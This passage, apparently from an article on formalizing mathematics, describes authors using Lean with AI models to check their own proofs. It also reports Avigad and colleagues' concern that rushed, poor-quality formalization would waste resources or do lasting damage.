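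Authors can also do the checking themselves. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes how he uses Lean to improve his own research and gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. An author who does this already understands the argument, so they are well placed to investigate any step that fails.

Avigad and colleagues support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible. They warn that formalizing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.
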